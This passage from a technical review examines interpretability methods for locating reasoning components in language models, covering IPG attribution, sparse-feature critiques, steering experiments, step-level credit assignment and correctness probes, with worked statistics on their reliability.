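According to Li and colleagues, the components lie in the middle-to-late layers, and a few coordinates account for most of the score. Their interventions can't confirm the location, because they followed earlier work by Dutta and colleagues and intervened only in those layers, leaving no early layers for comparison.

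Adding up the scores in each layer wouldn't answer the question either. If completeness held, each layer's scores would sum to the accuracy lost by blanking the residual stream at that layer. Blanking it at any depth removes nearly all of the accuracy, so the totals should be about equal, and any differences would come from approximations such as the fixed rollouts. The scores can only show how concentrated each layer's total is among its components.

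The evidence for concentration is more direct. Li and colleagues picked two layers at random in each model, varied how many of the top sparse features they strengthened, and found that strengthening a single feature was enough for a substantial gain.

Ma and colleagues also looked in middle-to-late layers, but for a different reason. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, they measured how much of each sparse feature's total activation came from the 30 tokens that activated it most. This share was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. Features in the middle layers depend less on particular words, which makes these layers the most likely place to find features that represent reasoning.

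### Transfer to a distilled model

Li and colleagues took the coordinates that IPG had chosen in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and, without repeating the attribution, strengthened the same coordinates in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This model learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Benchmark | Original (%) | Strengthened (%) | Extra problems solved |
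|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.21 | 78.01 | 37 |
| MATH-500 | 61.40 | 62.00 | 3 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.67 | 30.00 | 4 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.33 | 30.00 | 5 |

Distillation seems to strengthen reasoning components that the base model already has and to leave the internal structure of its reasoning largely unchanged.

Both models started from the weights of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the models' coordinates still correspond. If the models had started from different random weights, coordinate 940 would represent unrelated things in each, even with the same architecture. The transfer is good evidence that the correspondence survived both rounds of training. Showing that distillation also preserved the way the model reasons would require comparing the computations themselves.

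The most striking gains come from tests with only 30 questions each. Even if the model lost no correct answers, four changed answers would all go the same way by chance one time in eight, and five would one time in sixteen. A score of 30% on AIME 2024 is also about what Hochlehnert and colleagues describe for unmodified models of this kind. GSM8K offers better evidence, because a gain of 37 problems is statistically significant unless more than a quarter of the answers changed. But the experiment has no control with randomly chosen coordinates, so it doesn't show that these particular coordinates were responsible.

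One published solution from the distilled model shows how indirectly an intervention can work. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the model originally answered two. After Li and colleagues strengthened the highest-scoring coordinate in layer 20 by 10%, it answered three. Before reaching that answer, it listed six r's, including one after the letter b, then counted three, noted the contradiction and recounted. The model checked its result more effectively, but it hardly seems to have become better at counting.

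Galichin and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about training. They found their reasoning features only in models with reasoning capabilities, which suggests that training created them. Both findings can be true, because a coordinate keeps its number through fine-tuning even if what it represents changes, while a sparse autoencoder can find directions in the fine-tuned model that the original didn't use. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct had also already learned to write out solutions step by step, so it had some reasoning ability.

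### Rewards other than correctness

A reward for harmless responses also tests whether IPG finds components that affect the rewarded behavior. Strengthening the components it selected in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct made little difference to the share of harmless responses, but ablating them by setting them to zero lowered it from 89.52% to 85.81%. Ablating the most active coordinates instead lowered it only to 89.05%.

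The fall in the share of responses marked harmless suggests that the selected components help the model to refuse or to answer safely. General damage is a weaker explanation here than it would be for a fall in accuracy. Any damage to a model produces wrong answers, but a badly damaged model writes nonsense, which a classifier would presumably mark as harmless, so the share should rise. Milder damage might still disable refusals and leave the model otherwise fluent, and ablating random coordinates would show how often that happens.

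Li and colleagues don't compare the sets of components that different rewards select. For the distilled model, they ranked components by length and by reflective words. If the top components from these two rankings overlapped little with each other and with a set chosen for correctness, the selection would clearly depend on the reward.

### What the sparse features respond to

Li and colleagues interpreted the sparse features that IPG chose in Qwen2.5-Math by collecting the 17-token windows of GSM8K text around the points where each feature was most active. They associated the features with activities such as calculation, planning and summing up. They also strengthened single components and assessed the resulting solutions on semantic understanding, decomposition into steps, thoroughness and calculation. Feature 8053 in layer 20 mainly improved calculation, while coordinate 940 in the same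 layer affected both thoroughness and semantic understanding. This fits the idea that sparse features separate concepts that a coordinate mixes, but the evidence is only one chosen example of each.

Li and colleagues also found that three features from layer 24 were active at different stages of the solution. They split each solution into steps at the blank lines and placed step $i$ of $S$ at $(i-1)/(S-1)$, so that every solution ran from 0 to 1. They then divided this range into eight equal parts and measured the proportion of tokens in each part at which a feature was active.

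However, Qwen2.5-Math's published solutions tend to open with "To determine" and end with "Therefore" or "Thus" and a boxed answer. A feature that only detects "Therefore" would be active late, in passages that sum up, so its contexts and timing would not distinguish it from a feature that helps draw the conclusion.

### Can a single feature represent reasoning?

Ma and colleagues found that 45% to 90% of their features respond to inserted tokens, but they used a lenient threshold. They measured the rise in activation with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. They counted a feature as responsive if its highest d across several ways of inserting the tokens was at least 0.2, which is a small effect. With the threshold for a large effect, 0.8, between 23% and 66% of features respond in the main experiments, and 44% on average.

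Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, wrote the counterexamples for 248 of the features that didn't respond. A text without reasoning counted against a feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning samples, and a faithful paraphrase of real reasoning did if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. After at most ten rounds, none of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

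These tests included the sparse autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues trained on the distilled Llama model. None of its 40 analysed features qualified, though confidence in that verdict was less than high for seven of them. The standard is strict, and ten rounds of targeted search might disqualify a feature for almost any abstract concept. Running the same search on features with undisputed meanings would show how often a sound feature fails.

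Ma and colleagues support their explanation, that sparsity favours recurring words, with a simplified model of an activation during reasoning:

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over many other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. A sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.9. If the variation spreads over 100 directions, each of its coefficients is typically about 0.1 before shrinking. Only 15% of the variation's energy (the sum of its squared coefficients) then remains, compared with about 1% if it spreads over 400 directions.

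The autoencoders behind IPG have no such penalty and instead keep the 32 largest coefficients. In the same simplified model, 32 coefficients would retain about 80% of the energy if the variation were spread over 100 directions, and about 15% if it were spread over 1,500. The argument is therefore strong for IPG's features only if reasoning occupies a large part of the 1,536-dimensional stream, or if other content uses most of the 32 coefficients.

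Ma and colleagues list the IPG paper among work that finds features by comparing reasoning text with other text. IPG ranks features by their estimated effect on the reward, so the percentages don't apply to its selections. But a feature tied to a single word could still get a high IPG score. If writing "wait" leads the model to catch its mistakes, a feature that promotes "wait" will raise accuracy. The score would then correctly estimate the feature's effect, and only the label "reflection" would be in doubt. Li and colleagues cite the critique in passing, among work on steering, and don't answer it. They also don't report testing their own features with inserted words or paraphrases.

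The critique includes a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B, whose results Ma and colleagues describe as minimal changes or degradations. Strengthening each of three top features separately lowered GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may often have failed to produce a readable answer. The intervention was also far stronger than IPG's, adding twice the feature's maximum activation, whereas IPG's factor of 1.8 adds less than the current activation. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a milder intervention would do.

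Other groups have improved answers with features they selected for their association with particular words. In the conference version of their paper, Galichin and colleagues report that strengthening such features raised performance on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the features that promote the keywords of a reasoning strategy, fewer than 1% of the total, and then ranks them by how well they control the strategy. Steering with the selected features moved models from wrong lines of reasoning to right ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. A feature can evidently improve reasoning by changing which words the model writes, so a gain in accuracy doesn't establish that the feature represents the reasoning itself.

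## How can credit be divided among the steps of a long chain?

IPG gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, because the only reward arrives after the last token. In the lemon example, a coordinate's score rose by 0.085 when the model wrote "more than" in the right solution. The score would have risen by the same amount at "Let me think" if the coordinate had the same value and slope there, although that phrase doesn't affect whether the answer is 12 or 13. In a wrong solution, the model may correctly work out that the tree earns 7.50 dollars a year, but components that make this step more likely lose credit for it.

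Credit assignment is the problem of dividing responsibility for an outcome among the steps that led to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes outcome rewards, which are based only on the final answer, from process rewards, which are based on each intermediate step. Process rewards give more frequent feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier for a model to exploit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards are coarse and suggest improving them with step-level graders.

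### Noise in long solutions

Credit for filler averages out over many rollouts. Suppose the model opens half its solutions with "Let me think" and half with "First", and is right 70% of the time after either. Each opening then begins half of the right solutions and half of the wrong ones, so a component that favours one of them gets zero credit on average. Shared advantages therefore leave the average policy gradient correct. But an estimate from three or five rollouts also includes random contributions from hundreds of filler tokens.

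At the model's own activations, the slope at each token averages to zero whatever the text so far, so the contributions of different tokens are roughly uncorrelated and their variances add up. If a typical token contributes an amount of size $s$, a rollout of $T$ tokens has noise of about

$$s\sqrt{T}$$

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math writes about 550 tokens per solution and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B writes about 4,000, so the noise should be $\sqrt{4{,}000/550}\approx2.7$ times as large for the distilled model. This assumes that $s$ is the same for both models and that rewards stay on the same scale, which GRPO's normalisation ensures.

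Suppose, for example, that one decisive token adds 0.1 to a component's score on average, and every other token adds or subtracts about 0.02. A single 550-token rollout then has noise of 0.47, almost five times the signal. Reducing the standard error to half the signal takes about 88 rollouts, or 30 questions with three rollouts each. Rollouts of 4,000 tokens would require about 640, or 213 questions.

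Errors can grow in proportion to length at the other nine steps of IPG's path, where the slopes don't cancel. This would make them 7.3 times as large, rather than 2.7 times.

### Groups in which every rollout agrees

As noted earlier, a group that is all right or all wrong provides no signal. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, a group of $N$ rollouts agrees with probability

$$p^N+(1-p)^N$$

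The table applies this formula to Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy on two benchmarks, as if all the questions in each were equally difficult.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Groups of three that agree | Groups of five that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82% | 56% | 37% |
| AIME 2024 | 10% | 73% | 59% |

Of the 30 AIME questions, about 8 would produce a signal with groups of three, and about 12 with groups of five.

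Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes agreement more common. Suppose the model always solves 70% of the questions and solves each of the others 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 82%, but now 78% of groups of three and 73% of groups of five agree. The accuracies in the table come from greedy decoding, and sampled rollouts may be more or less accurate.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *InT* that, on a set of Olympiad-level problems, more than 80% of groups contained no right solution at the start of training. Larger groups help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

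### Measuring the chance of success at each step

The advantage in the policy-gradient formula can differ from token to token, so IPG could use step-level credit without any other change. The ideal credit for a step is the amount by which it changed the chance of success:

$$A(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from the text $s$. Over a whole rollout, these differences add up to the final reward minus the initial chance of success, so they divide the rollout's advantage exactly among its steps.

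In the two-step example, the model starts with a 0.739 chance of success. Suppose a rollout takes a bad first step, which lowers the chance to 0.3, and then recovers to give the right answer. A shared advantage credits both steps with $1-0.739=+0.261$. Step-level credit gives the bad step $0.3-0.739=-0.439$ and the recovery $+0.7$. The component in the example affects only the first step, so with step-level credit its contribution has the right sign in every rollout. The standard deviation of that contribution falls from 0.22 to 0.12, so an equally precise estimate needs less than a third as many rollouts. The reduction could be much larger for a long chain, because filler steps leave the chance of success unchanged and add nothing to the sum.

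Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, estimate $V$, which they call the potential, by having a model finish each partial solution 128 times and counting the right answers. On AIME 2024, they looked at right solutions to questions that the model sometimes got wrong. Across the six models tested, 36% to 62% of these solutions contained a sharp rise in the potential over a short stretch of text. One such rise came when Qwen2.5-7B identified a problem as symmetric in $x$ and $y$. The potential rose without substantial falls in only 15% to 45% of the solutions.

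Bachmann and colleagues also prove that the average potential of right solutions never falls from one token to the next. The average over all solutions, right and wrong, stays constant, but selecting the right ones favours those whose potential happened to rise. The result therefore doesn't show that the typical step helps.

In 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct solutions, the potential stayed near zero until close to the end and then jumped. Bachmann and colleagues associate this pattern with guessing. A shared advantage reinforces every step of such a solution, while step-level credit would give nearly all the reward to the last few tokens.

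Measuring the potential takes a lot of compute. Testing 20 points in a 4,000-token solution, with 128 samples per point, takes 2,560 continuations of about 2,000 tokens each, or about 5 million tokens. IPG would need this for every rollout. The difference between two points would still have a standard error of up to 6 percentage points, so only steps that change the potential by a large amount would be detectable.

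### Replacing whole sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled from the start of each sentence. They studied a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters on ten hard mathematics problems, using one right and one wrong solution to each. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. They defined the sentence's counterfactual importance as the KL divergence between the final answers in the two sets, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ.

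Leaving near-copies of a sentence out of the comparison can greatly change how much credit it gets. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time after writing a certain sentence or a paraphrase of it, and 20% of the time after writing any alternative. If it writes the sentence or a paraphrase in nine attempts out of ten, its chance of success just before that point is 74%. The sentence therefore raises the chance of success by 6 points, but success is 60 points more likely after it than after the alternatives. For a small change in a component, the policy gradient uses the 6-point figure. The 60-point figure is more relevant to an ablation that stops the model from writing the sentence at all.

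Sentences that made plans, expressed uncertainty or turned back from an earlier approach had the greatest counterfactual importance. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations mattered most. A calculation can supply the number the answer needs even when an earlier plan had already made the model almost certain to do the calculation.

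The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so resampling at every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations and 30 million tokens per solution. The KL divergence doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell, but the same continuations do. IPG could use the change in accuracy as the advantage for the whole sentence, or include only the slopes from the most important sentences, which would remove much of the noise.

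### Proposing a better step

Resampling rarely helps on problems the model almost never solves. Yang and colleagues instead give the model its own wrong solution and a correct reference solution, and ask it to find the first error and replace that step. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro locate the first errors, more than 60% came after the 50th step.

They tested the corrections on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model continued 32 times from each starting point.

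| The model continued from | Right answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| The steps before the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| The steps before the error, plus the error | 0.071% | 29 |
| The steps before the error, plus a correction | 1.56% | 80 |
| The same, with a correction written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |

The correction raised the success rate 22-fold, but the model succeeded about as often when it continued from just before the error as from just after it. Step-level credit based on the chance of success would therefore assign the error almost no blame. The model nearly always fails from that point anyway, so a mistake there can barely lower its chance of success. The correction helps because it is better than anything the model was likely to write.

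Some of the improvement may come from information in the reference solution, since the success rate rose only to 0.171% without it. Yang and colleagues discarded corrections that contained the final answer, but a correction can reveal a key idea without stating the answer. After they fine-tuned the model on corrections and then trained it with reinforcement learning, its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, another set of Olympiad-level problems, was nearly 14% higher than the base model's.

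Each correction provides two alternatives for the same point in the text, the error $y$ and its replacement $\tilde y$. A component's effect on the choice between them is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_i}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid s)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s)\Big]$$

In the lemon problem, this would identify components that favour "more than" over "at least" while the model sets up the inequality. The method needs no further rollouts and works even if every solution in a group is wrong. But it requires a reference solution, and the quality of the result depends on how accurately the model locates the first error.

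### Hiding parts of the solution

Masking avoids generating new text. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, use simple patterns to find up to ten spans in a solution, mostly calculations and sentences. They replace each span in turn with padding of the same length and measure how the log-probability of the answer $a$ changes:

$$D(s_k)=\log P(a\mid x,r_{-s_k})-\log P(a\mid x,r)$$

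Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is the full reasoning, and $r_{-s_k}$ is the reasoning with span $k$ hidden. If hiding a span causes a large fall, its tokens get more weight in training.

This made each training step 32% to 74% longer. On GSM8K, the weights raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points over standard training in three small models. With three runs per condition, the final improvement was statistically significant for only one model. Reversing the weights, so that unimportant spans counted most, gave lower accuracy than standard training in all three models, though the difference was only 0.3 points for one of them. This is useful evidence that the weights carry information.

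Khandoga and colleagues classed 10.9% of 13,737 spans as critical, meaning that masking the span lowered the answer's log-probability by more than 500. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with an answer of a few tokens. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among critical spans as among spans of low importance. For another 3.5% of spans, masking made the answer more likely.

The high scores for calculations match what Bogdan and colleagues found by forcing an answer. Both tests measure how much the answer depends on text already written, so both can miss the plan that produced the text. In the lemon problem, hiding "at least" would probably change little if a later line still included "$n$ is at least 12". Multiplying each token's advantage by these weights in IPG would reduce the noise from filler, but would also favour components involved in calculation over those involved in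 choosing the approach.

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives another reason for caution. When the model has access to privileged information, the largest shifts in token probability occur mostly at replaceable words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", rather than at tokens specific to the problem. The paper concludes that these shifts measure sensitivity to the extra information rather than a token's contribution to the answer. Its training method therefore moves some credit from the most sensitive tokens to the rest. A large change in probability is ambiguous both in this test and in masking, although the two tests differ.

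### Following attention to the answer

FlowTracer, the method in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, needs only one extra forward pass. It averages attention weights over the middle third of the layers and takes $W_{ik}$ as the strength of the connection from token $i$ to a later token $k$. Working backwards from the answer, it then computes how strongly each token connects to it:

$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k),\qquad W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

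The new weights $W'$ favour routes that reach the answer. Suppose token $i$ has a connection of 0.3 to a token with $h=0.5$ and a connection of 0.6 to a token with $h=0.1$. Then $h(i)=0.15+0.06=0.21$, and the first route gets $0.15/0.21$, or 71%, of the flow from $i$ despite its weaker connection. FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer through this network and gives more credit to tokens that carry more of it.

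The extra pass lengthened training by 2.2% to 4.5%. In a test on GSM8K, the researchers blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model write its solution again. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the least. But blocking the high-flow tokens changed whether the answer was correct in only 14.9% of cases. In another 31% of cases, the model must have replaced one wrong answer with another, unless the count of changed answers included differences in format.

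High-flow tokens are often punctuation marks, line breaks, operators and variable names. A transformer may use these positions to collect information from earlier text, so their activations could matter even if the tokens carry little meaning. Weighting IPG's slopes by flow would shift its attributions towards components at these positions.

Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on the token probabilities in each later sentence. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling also includes indirect ones. Blocking attention is therefore a poor substitute for resampling when measuring how a step affects the entire remainder of a solution.

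### Signed contributions that add up

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes a fixed response to tokens in the prompt. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the selected tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker, then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Tokens that support the response get positive scores, and those that oppose it get negative scores.

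Instead of the slope at one point, which ordinary backpropagation uses, DeltaTrace uses the secant slope, the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. For the function in the first section that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the secant slope between inputs 0 and 2 is ½. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives the full output change of 1, the same result as integrated gradients. When two quantities in a product both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. The scores then add up to the measured difference.

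On 100 mathematics problems, Liang and colleagues deleted tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the response became unlikely. DeltaTrace scored 0.2321 and FlashTrace, the best rival method, scored 0.3487, where lower is better. DeltaTrace also did best on 9 of the 12 other tasks.

DeltaTrace takes two forward runs and one backward pass. IPG could perhaps use DeltaTrace's secant slopes to replace its ten steps along the path with a single comparison between the full-strength and blanked layers. The contributions for a fixed rollout would then add up exactly to the difference in its log-probability. A researcher could score individual reasoning steps by treating the earlier part of a solution as the prompt. But DeltaTrace explains why a response was likely under the model, whether or not it was correct. IPG would still need the advantage to account for correctness, and a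 step-level advantage to distinguish a decisive step from filler.

### Does the written chain determine the answer?

Dividing credit among written steps makes sense only if those steps affect the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test this by cutting the reasoning off after each token and forcing the model to answer. If $p_k$ is the probability of its original answer after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ the probability after all of them, the Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is

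$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when one is 0 and the other 1. If the probability a model gives its answer jumped from 0 to 1 halfway through its reasoning, the CIR would be about 0.35. If the jump came after a seventh of the reasoning, the CIR would be about 0.1.

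Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with right-or-wrong rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell during training for 19 of them and ended below 0.1 for 18. They also measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. On puzzles where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained to answer directly did about as well as those trained to reason, and slightly better on average. On puzzles where either measure was high, models trained to reason scored 18 points higher.

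When CIR is close to zero, the model's answer is effectively fixed by the time it has processed the question. Assigning credit by step would then reveal no decisive step in the text, and IPG's slopes over hundreds of reasoning tokens would add mostly noise. The relevant components would be those that process the question, but a calculation that leaves out influence through attention would give them almost no credit.

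This is less likely to be a problem for the mathematics benchmarks that Li and colleagues used. The puzzles with the lowest CIR mostly involved manipulating matrices, bits or game boards, while CIR rose on an advanced geometry task and on a number puzzle called countdown. Bachmann and colleagues also found that a weaker model could solve some competition problems it had previously failed when given as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's reasoning. That text must contain useful information, although the stronger model might have reached the same answer without writing it. Measuring CIR for Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K and MATH-500 would test this more directly.

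Training can also make the chain matter more. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks with CIR near zero and fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. CIR then rose to about 0.4. Adding CIR to the reward also raised it, without reducing accuracy.

### Do small changes have unpredictable effects?

Long chains may be too erratic for gradients to describe. A commenter raised this objection to the earlier proposal for finding circuits along a chain of thought, and it applies equally to IPG. If a small intervention has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each sampled token, it will change at least one token in 42% of 550-token solutions and in 98% of 4,000-token ones, and everything after that token may differ too.

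However erratic the chains are, the share of right answers among enough rollouts gives a good estimate of the accuracy. This contradicts one reply, which said that there is no good way to estimate the average outcome if the process is truly chaotic. Accuracy also varies smoothly with an activation, but it might follow the gradient only over a range much smaller than the change from multiplying the activation by 1.1, in which case the gradient would not reliably predict the effect of that change.

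Another reply was that the effects of components may be fairly regular even if the gradient estimate is erratic. If so, comparing accuracy across many rollouts with a component active and many without it might measure its effect more reliably. The noise in this comparison doesn't grow with rollout length, because each rollout is scored 0 or 1. But detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 55% at two standard errors takes about 780 rollouts under each condition. Testing all 1,536 coordinates of one layer would take about 1.2 million rollouts, so this method is practical only for a shortlist or for groups of coordinates.

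On part of MATH-500, Li and colleagues set random groups of coordinates to zero and identified the groups whose removal reduced correctness most. They then measured what share of the coordinates in these groups also ranked in roughly the top 5% by IPG score. The overlap was 30.5% for Qwen2.5-Math and 24.6% for the distilled DeepSeek model, compared with 6.4% for random selections in both. The three attribution methods that use frozen text reached 7% to 9% on Qwen2.5-Math and were no better than random on the distilled model. IPG's scores are therefore still informative for chains of 4,000 tokens. The lower overlap on the distilled model may reflect the extra noise in longer chains, but the two models also differ in their training.

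## What other methods use correctness to find responsible components?

The simplest way to use correctness is to compare a model's internal state on problems it solves with its state on problems it fails. This requires one attempt per problem and no backpropagation. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses this comparison to find attention heads that can be steered to get more right answers.

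### Comparing right and wrong answers

One method prompts a model to answer mathematics problems without an explanation and marks the answers. For every attention head, it records the vector the head computes at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It averages these vectors separately over the problems the model got right and those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the head's correctness direction $\theta$. To steer a head, the method adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along $\theta$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

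A classifier can predict correctness from most heads, but this doesn't show that most heads affect the answer. An older method, Inference-Time Intervention, steers the heads from which a classifier best predicts correctness. It lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6%.

COMPASS instead ranks heads by how steering them would change the first word of the answer. In the example that Dutta and colleagues plot, right answers tended to begin with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the frequencies of first tokens among right and wrong answers. The score of a head is

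$$s=(p_+-p_-)^{\top}\,W_U\,W_O\,\sigma\theta$$

The matrix $W_O$ turns the head's output into an addition to the residual stream, and $W_U$ turns that addition into changes in the token scores. Suppose "To" opens 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while the dollar sign opens 30% and 60%. If steering a head raises the score of "To" by 0.2 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 0.1, the head gets $0.3\times0.2+(-0.3)\times(-0.1)=0.09$. A head gets zero if steering it changes both tokens' scores equally, even if it separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

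The score covers only the direct route from the head to the vocabulary and leaves out what the layers in between do with the head's output. Dutta and colleagues therefore don't use it to compare heads at different depths. Instead, they add up the positive scores in each layer. The totals are near zero for about the first two thirds of the network and rise sharply in the last few layers, from which they pick eight heads.

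Accuracy on GSM8K rose in all three models, in per cent:

| Model | Direct-answer prompt | The same, with eight heads steered | Prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2 | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4 | 88.0 | 96.1 |

For Llama, this is 223 more problems, far too many to be due to chance. But the gains aren't comparable with IPG's because the direct-answer prompt discourages the model from reasoning. Even with steering, Llama scores below the 85.89% that Li and colleagues measured for the same model without intervention.

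The controls are better than those for IPG. With Llama on MATH-500, steering the selected heads raised accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and pushing the selected heads by the same amount in a random direction gave 39.7%. On GSM8K, reversing the direction cut accuracy from 65.0% to 46.8%, while steering a single head raised it to 75.1%, more than half of the gain from steering eight. (The unsteered scores in these tests differ slightly from those in the main comparison.) Dutta and colleagues also chose the layers and the strength on 300 problems that they used for nothing else, but for the rival methods they reported the best accuracy over a range of strengths.

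These tests show that the selected heads and directions matter, but not what they do. In one reported setting, all of Llama's steered heads are in the last layer. No attention head above them can carry the change to later tokens, so steering can affect the rest of the solution only through the words the model picks. In one published problem, the model must work out how much milk Mary collects from 30 sheep if half of them give 1 kg a day and half give 2 kg. The original model answered 15 kg. The steered model began with "To find the total milk collected", worked out both halves and reached 45 kg. Dutta and colleagues agree that steering makes the model derive an answer instead of stating one. Forcing every unsteered answer to start with "To" would show how much of the gain comes from the opening word.

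The correctness direction also reflects how difficult the questions are. For GSM8K, COMPASS compares 800 questions that the model answered correctly with 800 others that it got wrong. The two averages will differ along any direction that represents how easy a question is, even if the model handles both kinds in the same way. IPG avoids this problem by comparing several attempts at the same question. COMPASS's gains show that its direction also contains something useful, which carries over to other problems. On GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of the GSM8K problems, the same settings raised Llama's accuracy from 60.4% to 71.1%. On HARP, a set of competition problems, settings chosen on MATH raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 35.4% to 49.1% but Llama's only from 21.5% to 22.7%.

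### Predicting success from the residual stream

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) train a small network, called a probe, to predict from the residual stream whether the model will succeed. They then look for the coordinates of the stream that the probe relies on. Like Li and colleagues, they call each coordinate a "neuron".

The probe $V$ reads the vector at some layer after each token and estimates the chance of a right answer. It learns from temporal-difference (TD) errors, the changes in its own estimate from one token to the next:

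$$\delta_t=\gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1}),\qquad \delta_{T+1}=r-V(s_T)$$

Here $r$ is the final mark and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. The loss is the sum of the squared errors. Suppose the probe gives the model a 0.6 chance of getting the lemon problem right, and the estimate drops to 0.2 once the model writes "at least". The answer is then marked wrong, so the errors are −0.4 and −0.2, and the loss is $0.16+0.04=0.20$. Training moves each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards the mark.

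If this loss is minimized exactly as written, the probe understates decisive steps. Suppose a model has an even chance of success until one step settles the outcome. The true values are 0.5 before the step and 1 or 0 after it, for a loss of $0.5^2=0.25$. A probe that instead answers 0.75 or 0.25 after the step has a lower loss, $2\times0.25^2=0.125$. Implementations usually avoid this by treating the later estimate as a fixed target, and Xu and colleagues may have done so too. In either case, the estimate before the step is 0.5, and they use the estimate at the end of the prompt to identify neurons.

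One method measures how strongly each coordinate of the residual stream feeds into a probe that predicts success, by adding up the absolute weights on the coordinate's connections. It then removes the coordinates with the smallest totals and checks whether the probe still works. With 1% of the coordinates left, the probe predicted success about as well as with all of them. The remaining coordinates are called value neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose residual stream has 3,584 coordinates, 1% is about 36.

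The probe predicts correctness only moderately well. Xu and colleagues measure this by the AUC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen solved problem above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two benchmarks, the probe averaged 0.67 at the end of the prompt, while question length alone averaged 0.62. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted better than the probe on both benchmarks. At the end of the finished solution, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

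### Predicting success is different from producing it

A coordinate can predict success without contributing to it. If one coordinate tracks the length of the question, and the model fails more often on long questions, a probe can use that coordinate to predict failure. But setting it to zero doesn't shorten the question and may not change the answer. In contrast, a component that copies numbers from the question may have the same value whether the model succeeds or fails. A probe couldn't use it to predict success, even though the model couldn't solve anything without it. IPG would give the length coordinate a score near zero, because changing it doesn't change the rewards, and could give the copying component a high score.

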